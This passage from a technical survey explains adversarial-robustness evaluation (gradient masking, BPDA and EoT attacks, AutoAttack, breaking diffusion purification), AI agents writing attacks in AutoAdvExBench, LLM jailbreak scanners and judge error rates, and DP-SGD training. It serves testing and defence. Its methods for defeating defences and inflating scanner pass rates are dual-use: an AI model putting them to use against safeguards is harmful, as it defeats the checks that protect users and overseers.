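It also covers only changes with a small L2 length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so shifting each one by 0.0058, or about one and a half brightness steps, already produces a change with an L2 length of 0.32. The usual L-infinity limit for these images is eight steps. An adversarial patch or a rotation will usually fall outside the radius too.

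A developer who works with standardised values has to convert the radius back to the original scale, as with perturbation limits. Certification code can also contain bugs. Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed errors in three established neural network verifiers, which are tools meant to prove robustness by analysing the network itself.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Defences without a proof often score well because of gradient masking. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can cause this. Some defences include a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others add randomness, so the gradient changes between runs. The rest pass the input through a network repeatedly, which can make the gradient shrink to almost zero or grow extremely large.

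Rounding is the simplest case. Suppose a defence rounds an input of 0.50 to the nearest tenth, and the model multiplies the result by 2. A tiny change to the input leaves the rounded value at 0.5, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the input. The model looks robust, but reducing the input to 0.44 would lower the rounded value to 0.4 and the score from 1.0 to 0.8.

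An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. For rounding, the standard method is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack applies the real defence when it computes the model's output, but replaces the defence with a smooth function when it computes the gradient. The simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. In the example, BPDA gives a gradient of 2, so the attack correctly lowers the input. ART's preprocessing defences use the identity function for the gradient unless they supply their own gradient.

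For random defences, attackers use expectation over transformation (EoT), which computes the gradient for several random draws and follows the average.

Adversarial attacks work well against JPEG compression used as a defence. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) attacked compression defences placed in front of a standard ImageNet classifier. With JPEG, accuracy fell to 5.2% at an L-infinity limit of 4/255 and to 0.24% at 8/255. Newer compression models that fill in realistic detail, such as plausible leaf textures, did better. The best kept about 21% accuracy at 8/255 and 8% at 16/255.

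Räber and colleagues conclude that realism adds some robustness and that masking doesn't explain the difference. However, most of their attacks ran for only ten PGD iterations, so a longer search might reduce the 21% further.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the simplest form of BPDA, which approximates the gradient by treating the defence as if it did nothing, should work against JPEG compression and blurring because their output is close to the original image. Defences that rebuild the image with a generative model change it much more, which makes the approximation poor, so an attacker needs the defence's real gradient or a better substitute.

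### The studies that broke published defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine claimed robustness to white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's new attacks broke six of them completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences used adversarial training.

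ART includes versions of several of the broken defences. Two examples are thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of binary digits, and PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move an image towards more typical pixel values. Researchers can use them to reproduce old results, but their inclusion in ART is not evidence that they work.

The 2018 study also gave five warning signs of masking:

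- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no perturbation limit fail on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation limit does not make the attack more successful.

Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs of gradient masking as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the signs miss some cases of masking in defences that inject random noise into the network. A developer who sees one of the signs should distrust the result, but seeing none of them is only weak evidence that the defence works.

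After 2018, many researchers tested their own defences with adaptive attacks before publishing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences and broke them all. The original tests had been called adaptive but were incomplete. The result shows that a defence's inventors may miss its weakness even when they look for it. It doesn't show that every published defence fails, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different strategies.

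No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and the study concluded that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated". By 2025, Carlini and colleagues had counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work had shown to be ineffective.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so researchers also wanted a standard test that anyone could run. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020. The user sets a norm and a limit, and AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

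- **APGD** with the cross-entropy loss.
- **APGD** again, with the DLR loss in case the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.
- **FAB**, short for fast adaptive boundary, is a minimum-norm attack. It treats the nearby decision boundary as flat, steps to the closest point on it, and pulls the result back towards the original image.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box attack that needs no gradients. It changes the colours of randomly placed squares and keeps each change that raises the loss.

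AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four of its attacks. Square Attack matters most when a defence masks its gradients, because the other three attacks rely on gradients and may all fail. According to Talluri, Croce and Hein first tested AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models. Robust accuracy was lower than published in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

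RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their robust accuracy. It runs AutoAttack on each entry and also shows the lowest robust accuracy from any other credible attack. Every model is tested under the same perturbation limits, which *VanillaBench* (2026) lists as 8/255 in L-infinity for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet.

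In July 2026, the CIFAR-10 list for L-infinity attacks had 98 defended models, the newest from 2024. The leader, an adversarially trained model from that year, correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% under attack at a limit of 8/255. The leader on CIFAR-100 correctly classifies 42.66% under attack at the same limit. The best listed CIFAR-10 model therefore still misclassifies about one small photograph in four when an attacker has full access to it.

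Older entries show how much adversarial training improved robustness. An undefended CIFAR-10 model scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The 2018 model that popularised adversarial training with PGD scores 44.04% under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images is over seven points lower, at 87.14%. A 2020 method that trains much faster reached 43.21% under attack with a smaller network.

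One model is proven robust on at least 32.24% of test images, and AutoAttack measured 32.64%. The true figure must lie between the two, so AutoAttack found an adversarial example for almost every image that had one. Making the model provably robust greatly reduced its accuracy, and it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### Where AutoAttack overrates a defence

AutoAttack is less accurate on models with unusual components. RobustBench lists several such models whose scores fell under another attack. All the figures below are for L-infinity limits of 8/255 or very slightly less.

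| Defence | Images | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Attack that lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | APGD with BPDA |
| Stable neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack plus examples made against the underlying model |
| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% | APGD, then 30 restarts of Square Attack |

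MeanSparse adds a step to a trained network to remove small variations in its internal values. It would rank first on both RobustBench lists based on the AutoAttack results, but it ranks second on each because of the BPDA results.

The stable neural ODE, a more serious case, adds a block to an existing model that is meant to pull slightly altered inputs back towards the same result. Under AutoAttack, the block appeared to add almost five points to the underlying model's score of 66.58%. But when the new model was tested on adversarial examples made against the underlying model, its score fell to 64.20%. The block had made AutoAttack less effective and probably made the model slightly less robust.

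RobustBench tries to exclude the defences that AutoAttack handles worst. According to its PyPI page, it does not accept models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each prediction. It also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. A developer who runs AutoAttack through a toolkit gets none of these checks.

Detectors need separate treatment because AutoAttack is designed only to change the model's label, not to avoid rejection. If the developer leaves the detector out of the wrapper, the test covers only the classifier, but including it usually adds a sharp accept-or-reject threshold with no useful gradient. An attack on the whole system has to search for an input that produces both a wrong answer and a low suspicion score.

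Gradient masking can occur even in an ordinary undefended model. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. They assumed an attacker who prints the ballots and adds a faint pattern to an empty bubble so that the scanner reads it as marked. They attacked their own models because voting machine makers have not published theirs.

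On the three convolutional networks, PGD and APGD failed on some images even with no perturbation limit, because numerical error turned gradients into zeros. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero if the correct label's score exceeds the other label's score by more than about 104.

The DLR loss avoids this problem, but its formula uses the third-highest score, and a model with two labels has only two scores. Mahmood and colleagues rewrote the loss for two labels, and the attacks began to work. Printing and scanning the ballots weakened the patterns considerably, but some attacks still succeeded often enough to change a close result, since a 5% success rate would suffice in some elections.

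### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification has most of the features that make a defence hard to test. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds random noise to an incoming image and has a diffusion model remove it, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's changes. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

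*DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why AutoAttack fails on diffusion-based purification. The gradient has to pass through dozens of denoising steps and may vanish or explode. Storing the intermediate results of those steps takes a lot of memory. The added noise also makes each run different.

At first, testers saved memory by approximating the gradient. *ADBM* (2024) reports that DiffPure's inventors used an approximation that later studies found flawed. Gradient checkpointing is safer. It stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest, which gives the full gradient but takes longer.

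The choice of attack makes a large difference to measured robustness. Habibi and colleagues quote a robust accuracy of 71.29% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and the version of AutoAttack for random defences. Using stronger attacks at the same limit, *ADBM* measured between 42% and 49%, depending on how much noise the defence added. The two tests may have used different classifiers, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

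In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attribute diffusion-based purification's reputation for robustness to two testing mistakes, one of which is computing inaccurate gradients through the diffusion model. With correct gradients, an attack can make the diffusion model itself produce an adversarial image instead of a clean one.

The other mistake is to test each altered image only once. Suppose an image gets past 10% of random purifications. A single test will usually record the defence as successful, but an attacker who can submit the image 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. *DiffBreak* reports that the defence's robustness collapses when both mistakes are corrected. According to Talluri, taking a majority vote over several purifications did not prevent this.

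Averaging over more random purifications doesn't always strengthen an attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *DiffHammer* that this averaging, called expectation over transformation (EoT), can produce a poor attack direction because different purifications call for different changes, and the average may suit none of them. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to exploit. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) notes a related problem with AutoAttack, whose version for random defences was sometimes weaker against diffusion purification than its standard version.

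This history matters for newer claims about random defences. In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues reported 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a classifier whose internal units behave like coupled oscillators with random starting states. The classifier uses neither adversarial training nor purification. Its score is higher than the RobustBench leader's, but it comes from AutoAttack's random version with 20 draws per gradient, the same kind of test on which DiffPure scored 71.29%.

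Habibi and colleagues warn against comparing their score directly with RobustBench's. They ran PGD with up to 100 steps, Square Attack and attacks transferred from another model. These tests rule out some simple kinds of gradient masking, but an adaptive attack by outside researchers would be a stronger test.

### AutoAdvExBench and attacks written by AI agents

The shortage of people who can write adaptive attacks may ease if AI agents can do the work. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether they can by giving an agent a defence's code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images to alter. The agent may also read the paper that introduced the defence, although this did not help in early experiments. The agent succeeds if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

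To find defences, Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 research papers. They used a simple text classifier to narrow these to about 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, then a language model to pick out 1,652 that might describe defences. From these, they chose 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another to be worth including.

The team could run the defences from only 46 of the 211 papers, or 22%. Most of the others failed after a few hours of effort because they needed obsolete versions of libraries or lacked instructions for installation or for training a model. Outsiders who want to check a published defence will therefore often be unable to run it, though the team stresses that this does not make the papers wrong.

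The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations because some papers had more than one. Carlini and colleagues added 24 defences from a Google course on testing robustness. These use the same ideas as real defences, but their code is short and clear because students have to attack it as an exercise.

The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025) reported that the agents together broke 87% of the exercise-style defences and 37% of the real-world ones. The best single model named in the paper, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many of the exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences. Success on tidy exercise code is therefore a poor guide to success on research code.

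In an earlier run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to produce predictions in a form that an attack could use, and obtained gradients for 22. One-step FGSM worked on 13 and iterative PGD on 11. Most of the failures therefore came before the attack itself, in running the code and getting gradients from it. No model in that early test broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have.

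The 37% result dates from mid-2025 and does not show what current agents can do. The public results in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* stop at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody appears to have published a score for a model newer than Opus 4. Agents have since made progress on related work. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents designed new attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

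These results also qualify the 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. An agent can read a defence's code, write an attack for it and revise the attack when it fails, although no fixed program has replaced the expert. A developer can now run such an agent alongside AutoAttack and the other standard tests. In the early runs, each attempt on a defence cost $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model.

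## Testing tools for language models

ART and Foolbox test an image classifier by making small numerical changes to its input and counting how many labels it gets wrong. Neither step works well for the language models behind chatbots.

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attack can raise a pixel's value in an image from 0.50 to 0.53, but no token lies 0.03 away from "dog", so PGD's small steps don't produce text. Testers could limit the number of changed words instead, but that is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, since changing one word can turn "take this pill with food" into "take this pill without food".

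A perturbation limit is also the wrong model of the attacker, because someone who wants a chatbot to write malware can type anything and doesn't have to start from an innocent message. Many language models are available only through online services, so the attacker has no access to their gradients.

Errors are also harder to count. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a chatbot asked for fake news might refuse, write a convincing story or write an obvious joke. Somebody has to decide which of these responses count as failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) identifies this open-endedness as the reason robustness is harder to measure for text than for classification.

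Developers test language models with scanners, which send a model many prompts, score its replies and write a report. Two of the best known are garak, from NVIDIA, and PyRIT, from the Microsoft team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

### How a scan works

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare their scanner to Nmap, a program that finds computers and services on a network by sending out packets and analysing the responses. A garak scan uses four main kinds of component:

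- A **generator** connects garak to the target, which can be a bare model or a whole application with its own filters and tools.
- A **probe** supplies prompts that test for one weakness, such as leaking private data or recommending software packages that don't exist.
- A **buff** is an optional step that changes the prompts, for example by translating them.
- A **detector** checks each reply for the failure in question, often with a keyword search or a classifier.

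Version 0.18.0 of garak has more than 190 probes. For each one, it prints how many replies passed out of the total, such as 840/840. It also saves a detailed log, a summary page and a list of "hits", the replies that a detector counted as failures.

PyRIT has similar parts with different names. According to Microsoft, an attack takes prompts from a dataset, passes them through converters, sends them to a target and uses a scorer to assess the replies. PyRIT keeps the conversations and scores in a database. Developers can run a ready-made set of tests or assemble their own.

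PyRIT can also hold a conversation with the target, in which a second language model writes each new message in response to the target's last reply. Song (2026) explains in *Scoring Scorers* that a "true" score from the scorer ends the conversation immediately. A false alarm can therefore stop a test that would have found a real failure a few messages later.

### What a pass rate depends on

A pass rate depends first on the choice of prompts. garak's *FAQ* states that its results lack scientific validity and that scores from different probes are not comparable. If a model passes 95% of toxicity tests and 80% of data-leakage tests, the leakage prompts may simply be harder.

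Different scanners also give very different results for the same model. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compares four scanners on four models. The table shows how often each scanner recorded a successful jailbreak, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

| Model | garak | PyRIT | Giskard | CyberSecEval |
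|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 73% | 8% | 57% | 51% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 7% | 10% | 45% |
| Mistral Small | 59% | 30% | 18% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 9% | 8% | 49% |

Command R looks like the weakest model under three of the scanners and one of the strongest under PyRIT. The scanners have changed a great deal since 2024, so these figures don't describe current versions. They still show that "passed a jailbreak scan" means little without the scanner's name and version.

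Because the prompts in an open-source scanner are public, a developer can also train a model to refuse them. This raises the model's pass rate without making it much safer against new prompts. Some defences that did well on fixed prompt sets have failed adaptive tests, in which the tester designs prompts for the particular defence. Both scanners now offer some tests that adjust to the target's replies.

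The number of tries matters because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. By default, garak sends each prompt five times, so a probe with five prompts produces 25 replies. If five of those replies are hits, the overall hit rate is 20%, whether each prompt succeeded once or one prompt succeeded every time and the others never did. An attacker with five tries would succeed with any of the prompts in the first case, but with only one of them in the second.

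To separate these cases, garak's *Reporting* page describes a measure called hit@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. For a prompt with n replies, of which c are hits,

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one hit in five replies, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 40%, and hit@5 is 100%. garak averages this over the prompts. In the example, hit@5 is 100% if every prompt succeeded once and 20% if one prompt accounted for all the hits.

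Scan results can also depend on the system prompt, the developer's instructions that a chatbot usually receives before the user's message. The default in garak is "You are an AI model and this is a system prompt". An airline's chatbot, with its own instructions and filters, may behave quite differently, so the airline should scan the finished application as well as the model inside it.

Some of garak's summary figures depend on other models too. Its *Calibration* page explains that the scanner compares each pass rate with those of a group of recent models. A model can score well above average and still fail often if the others fail more often. garak can also combine the results into one number from 1 to 5, but its *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* page calls relying on that number instead of the full report "a security risk".

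### How scoring errors distort the results

The other major influence is the judge, which is the keyword search, classifier or language model used to decide whether each reply is a failure. Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when harmful replies are rare.

Suppose a scan collects 1,000 replies, of which 20 are harmful. The judge catches 80% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

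| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | about 20 | about 960 | 980 |
| Total | about 36 | about 964 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 36 flags, or about 45%, are correct. The reported failure rate would be 3.6%, when the true rate is 2%. If the developer then halved the number of harmful replies to 10, the judge would flag about 28 replies, and the measured rate would fall only to 2.8%.

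A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, this gives (0.0356 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.02, the correct answer. The correction doesn't identify which flags are wrong, so somebody still has to read the flagged replies. Reading 36 replies is easy, but the four harmful ones that the judge missed are hard to find because only about one in 240 unflagged replies is harmful.

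Trying a prompt more times makes a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, a prompt that never works has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm in five tries and an 87% chance in 100.

garak allows for judge errors in its confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty in each hit rate, but only for detectors whose error rates its developers have measured. For the others, it assumes a perfect detector. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* page ranks the measured detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful replies caught):

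F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The judge in the example has a precision of 45% and a recall of 80%, so its F1 is 0.58, which garak labels "moderate". On a test set in which half the replies were harmful, the same judge would have a precision of 98% and an F1 of 0.88, which garak would label "excellent". A high F1 on a balanced test set therefore doesn't guarantee reliable flags in a scan where failures are rare.

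### How often real judges disagree

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much the judge alone affects the result. They took 520 harmful requests from a public dataset and applied two published attacks to two Llama models. They then ran each of eight judges on all 2,080 replies: a search for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different sets of instructions. One researcher also hand-labelled the 1,040 replies to the weaker attack.

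On those 1,040 replies, the human labels gave success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, too close to tell which model was more vulnerable. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A classifier from the HarmBench test suite gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, a gap that could be due to chance. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, a statistically significant gap in the opposite direction.

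The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful replies, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's classifier received only the reply, not the request, and wrongly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

The eight judges agreed mainly on the easy cases. They were unanimous on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but the 112 disputed replies included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled harmful.

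Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, which some judges treated as a parody and others flagged for violence. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When GPT-4o rated replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did.

The human labels came from one person, and someone else might have labeled some cases differently. Even so, the judges disagreed with one another enough that a difference of a few percentage points between two models may come from the choice of judge. Large differences are more reliable, since the stronger attack's success rate was at least 58 percentage points higher than the weaker one's under every judge.

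*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges on harder material. People labelled 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 of them, or 22%, harmful. Four other judges were little better than chance at telling the real failures from the false alarms. Having the judges vote didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. The first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, so these results don't measure how accurate judges are in an ordinary scan, but a second automated judge may be little help in checking the first one's flags.

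The direction of judges' errors varies. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a defence for models that take spoken input, a language model judge agreed with human labels on 90.8% of 500 replies. It flagged 43 safe replies as unsafe and missed only three unsafe ones, so it overstated how often replies were unsafe. Song reports errors in both directions at Microsoft, where harmful replies with polite wording and disclaimers could get past the judge.

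Microsoft now tests PyRIT's judges against several hundred human-labelled replies. In Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics*, the judge with the highest F1 used GPT-4o to detect refusals and counted every other reply as a successful attack. It caught 96% of the successful attacks, but its published precision of 76% implies that it also flagged about 28% of the failed ones. Another GPT-4o judge, which assessed success directly, flagged only about 8% of the failed attacks but missed 45% of the successful ones.

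A developer who wants to find every failure would choose the first judge and accept more reading. Comparing two models requires the error rates of whichever judge is used, preferably measured on replies from those models. Newer judge models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and a developer can check this by labelling a sample of replies by hand.

### What scanners do well

Scanners are well suited to regression testing, which checks whether a change to a system has broken something that used to work. For example, a developer can run the same scan before and after changing a system prompt. If the pass rate on a data-leakage probe falls from 99% to 90%, the change probably caused a problem, even if neither figure is an accurate estimate of the risk. The comparison is valid only if the scanner version, settings and judge stay the same. garak's summary-score tool prints a checksum,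 a short code that differs if two runs are not comparable.

Automated tools can test for far more kinds of failure than a person can. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that PyRIT moved Microsoft's team from fully manual testing to testing with automated support. Automation also lets the team repeat a test often enough to estimate how frequently a failure occurs. A developer without security experience can run garak's probes and find known weaknesses before an attacker does.

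The log from a garak scan contains the model settings, every prompt, every reply and the score for each reply, so an auditor can later check what the developer tested. If the judge turns out to be unreliable, the developer can score the saved replies again with a better judge.

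## Training with differential privacy

Opacus, TensorFlow Privacy and JAX-Privacy change how a model is trained so that the finished model has a differential privacy guarantee, whereas attack toolkits and scanners look for weaknesses in a model that is already trained. The libraries' main algorithm is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It limits how much any one example can influence each update to the model, then adds random noise to hide the influence that remains.

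### One step of DP-SGD

Each training step has six parts:

1. Sample a batch of examples at random.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to length C if it is longer than that.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the expected batch size B and use the result to update the parameters.

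In symbols, the code replaces each gradient g with

clip(g) = g / max(1, ‖g‖₂ / C)

and updates the model with

(1/B) × [ Σ clip(gᵢ) + N(0, σ²C²I) ].

Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1. The gradient (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so clipping divides it by 5 and gives (0.6, 0.8). The gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is.

When each example's gradient is clipped to a norm of at most C, adding or removing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, and the noise only has to mask a change of that size. Clipping the batch's average gradient instead would not limit each example's influence in this way. One example with a very large gradient could still turn the average in its direction, so the noise would have to mask the entire update.

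Clipping also distorts what the model learns. The gradients (3, 4) and (−0.6, −0.8) add to (2.4, 3.2), but they cancel out if each is first clipped to a maximum norm of 1. Examples with large gradients, usually the ones the model handles worst, lose the most influence.

The Opacus example in Meta's *Train PyTorch models with Differential Privacy* uses a noise multiplier of 1.1, a clipping length of 1.0 and a batch size of 1,024. The noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient therefore has a standard deviation of 1.1 / 1,024, or about 0.0011. Because every parameter gets its own noise, the total length of the noise in a model with a million parameters is about 0.0011 × √1,000,000 = 1.1, while the averaged gradient before noise can be no longer than 1. Training still works because the noise points in a new direction at each step and largely averages out, while the gradients tend to point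 in similar directions.

A batch ten times larger would cut the noise in the average to a tenth, so private training uses very large batches, usually far larger than a graphics processor (GPU) can hold. Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, used batches of about 25,000 images, although fewer than 300 fitted in memory at once. The code processes each batch in pieces, adds up the clipped gradients, and adds noise once at the end. Opacus has a built-in tool for this.

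### Sampling and the privacy accountant

The privacy accountant computes ε for a whole training run from the noise multiplier, the sampling rate (the chance that a given record is in a given batch), the number of steps and δ. The result does not depend on the model's size or the contents of the data, so a developer can compute ε before training starts. The developer can also choose a target ε and calculate how much noise it requires.

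Random sampling strengthens the guarantee because an attacker doesn't know which batches contained a given record, and most contained no trace of it. Take a simplified case in which each step would have a guarantee of ε with δ = 0 if it used every record. If each record instead has probability q of being in the batch, the step's guarantee becomes

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

With ε = 1 and a sampling rate of 1%, ε′ is about 0.017.

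Over 1,000 such steps, simple addition gives a total ε of 17. This total is too high because it assumes that every step reveals as much as it possibly could. Some steps make the record's presence look more likely and others less likely, so the evidence partly cancels. A standard theorem that allows for this gives a total of about 2.9 with δ = 10⁻⁵. Modern accountants get a still lower total by tracking how the evidence from each step is distributed. A better accountant lets the developer add less noise for the same ε, which improves the model without weakening the privacy guarantee.

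Standard accounting assumes Poisson sampling, in which the code decides at each step, separately for each record, whether to include it in the batch. Batch sizes therefore vary, with a standard deviation of about 32 if the expected size is 1,024 and the dataset is large. Some records also appear more often than others, and about 37% have not appeared at all by the time the code has drawn as many examples as the dataset contains.

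Ordinary training code instead shuffles the dataset and works through it in equal batches. By default, Opacus's make_private function replaces the developer's data loader with one that does Poisson sampling, as *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) describes. Developers who shuffle but report an ε computed for Poisson sampling may overstate their privacy substantially, as Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*

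Poisson sampling can be improved on. *Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) studies a method that puts every record in the same number of randomly chosen batches. Under Poisson sampling, a record expected to appear in 10 of 1,000 batches has roughly a 1-in-300 chance of appearing in 20 or more, and each extra appearance gives an attacker more evidence. Fixing the number of appearances prevents this. In tests of more than 60 realistic configurations, the method needed up to 9.6% less noise than Poisson sampling for the same guarantee. It requires its own accountant, which Dong and Özgür have published.

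### How Opacus gets a gradient for each example

Machine-learning frameworks normally compute one gradient for a whole batch, which is much faster than computing one per example. Private training needs the separate gradients, or at least their lengths, and most of its extra computation goes into getting them.

TensorFlow Privacy wraps an existing optimizer in code that clips gradients and adds noise. Opacus uses hooks, which are functions that PyTorch runs whenever data passes forwards or backwards through a layer. The hooks record each layer's inputs, a, and the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs, b. For a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, one example's gradient is the outer product of b and a, a matrix containing each entry of b multiplied by each entry of a.

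Storing these matrices takes memory proportional to the batch size times the number of trainable parameters. Ghost clipping avoids storing them by using the fact that

‖gradient‖² = ‖a‖² × ‖b‖².

If a = (3, 4) and b = (1, 2), the gradient's entries are 3, 4, 6 and 8, and their squares add up to 125. Multiplying the squared lengths of a and b, 25 and 5, gives the same answer without computing the matrix.

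Ghost clipping makes two backward passes. The first finds the length of each example's gradient by adding up the squared lengths from all the layers. Each example's loss is then multiplied by min(1, C / length). The second is an ordinary backward pass on the sum of the reweighted losses, which produces the sum of the clipped gradients. For layers where the formula doesn't work, Opacus uses fast gradient clipping, which computes the per-example gradients for one layer, measures them and discards them before moving to the next layer.

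Ghost clipping uses much less memory than standard Opacus. PyTorch's *Enabling Fast Gradient Clipping and Ghost Clipping in Opacus* reports tests that trained the last three layers of BERT, a text model with over 100 million parameters, on a 16 GB GPU. With batches of 128, ordinary training used 1.04 GB, standard Opacus 4.55 GB and ghost clipping 1.32 GB. With batches of 1,024, standard Opacus ran out of memory. Ghost clipping and ordinary training each used 12.7 GB, but ghost clipping took 5 seconds per step, compared with 4.2 for ordinary training. On an internal Meta model with about 100 billion parameters, 40 million of them trainable, ghost clipping used 95% less memory than standard Opacus.

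Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues found similar savings with other packages' versions of ghost clipping. On a mid-sized image model, a 40 GB GPU could process 268 images at once in ordinary training, 257 with ghost clipping and only 35 with standard Opacus. Across ten image models, standard Opacus was between 2.6 and 8 times slower than ordinary training, and efficient clipping roughly halved that slowdown.

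Ghost clipping loses its advantage on long texts. A layer's gradient for one text is a sum over all its tokens, so ghost clipping computes the gradient's length by comparing every token with every other, which takes about 2T² numbers for a text of T tokens. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the gradient has 16.8 million entries, while ghost clipping needs 2.1 million numbers for a text of 1,024 tokens and 33.6 million for one of 4,096.

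*Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the gradient's length from random projections, so memory grows in proportion to the sequence length T instead of T². The estimate can be too low, so the privacy accounting allows for the error. On Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, the method used up to 40% less memory and half the computation for the largest linear layer, with no loss of quality.

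Ghost clipping also doesn't help much when few parameters are trainable. Many developers fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. PyTorch's *Enabling Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP2) in Opacus* gives speeds for LoRA on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Ordinary training processed 18,311 tokens per second, Opacus with plain hooks 17,530, and ghost clipping 11,602. The per-example gradients were small enough to store, so ghost clipping's second backward pass was unnecessary.

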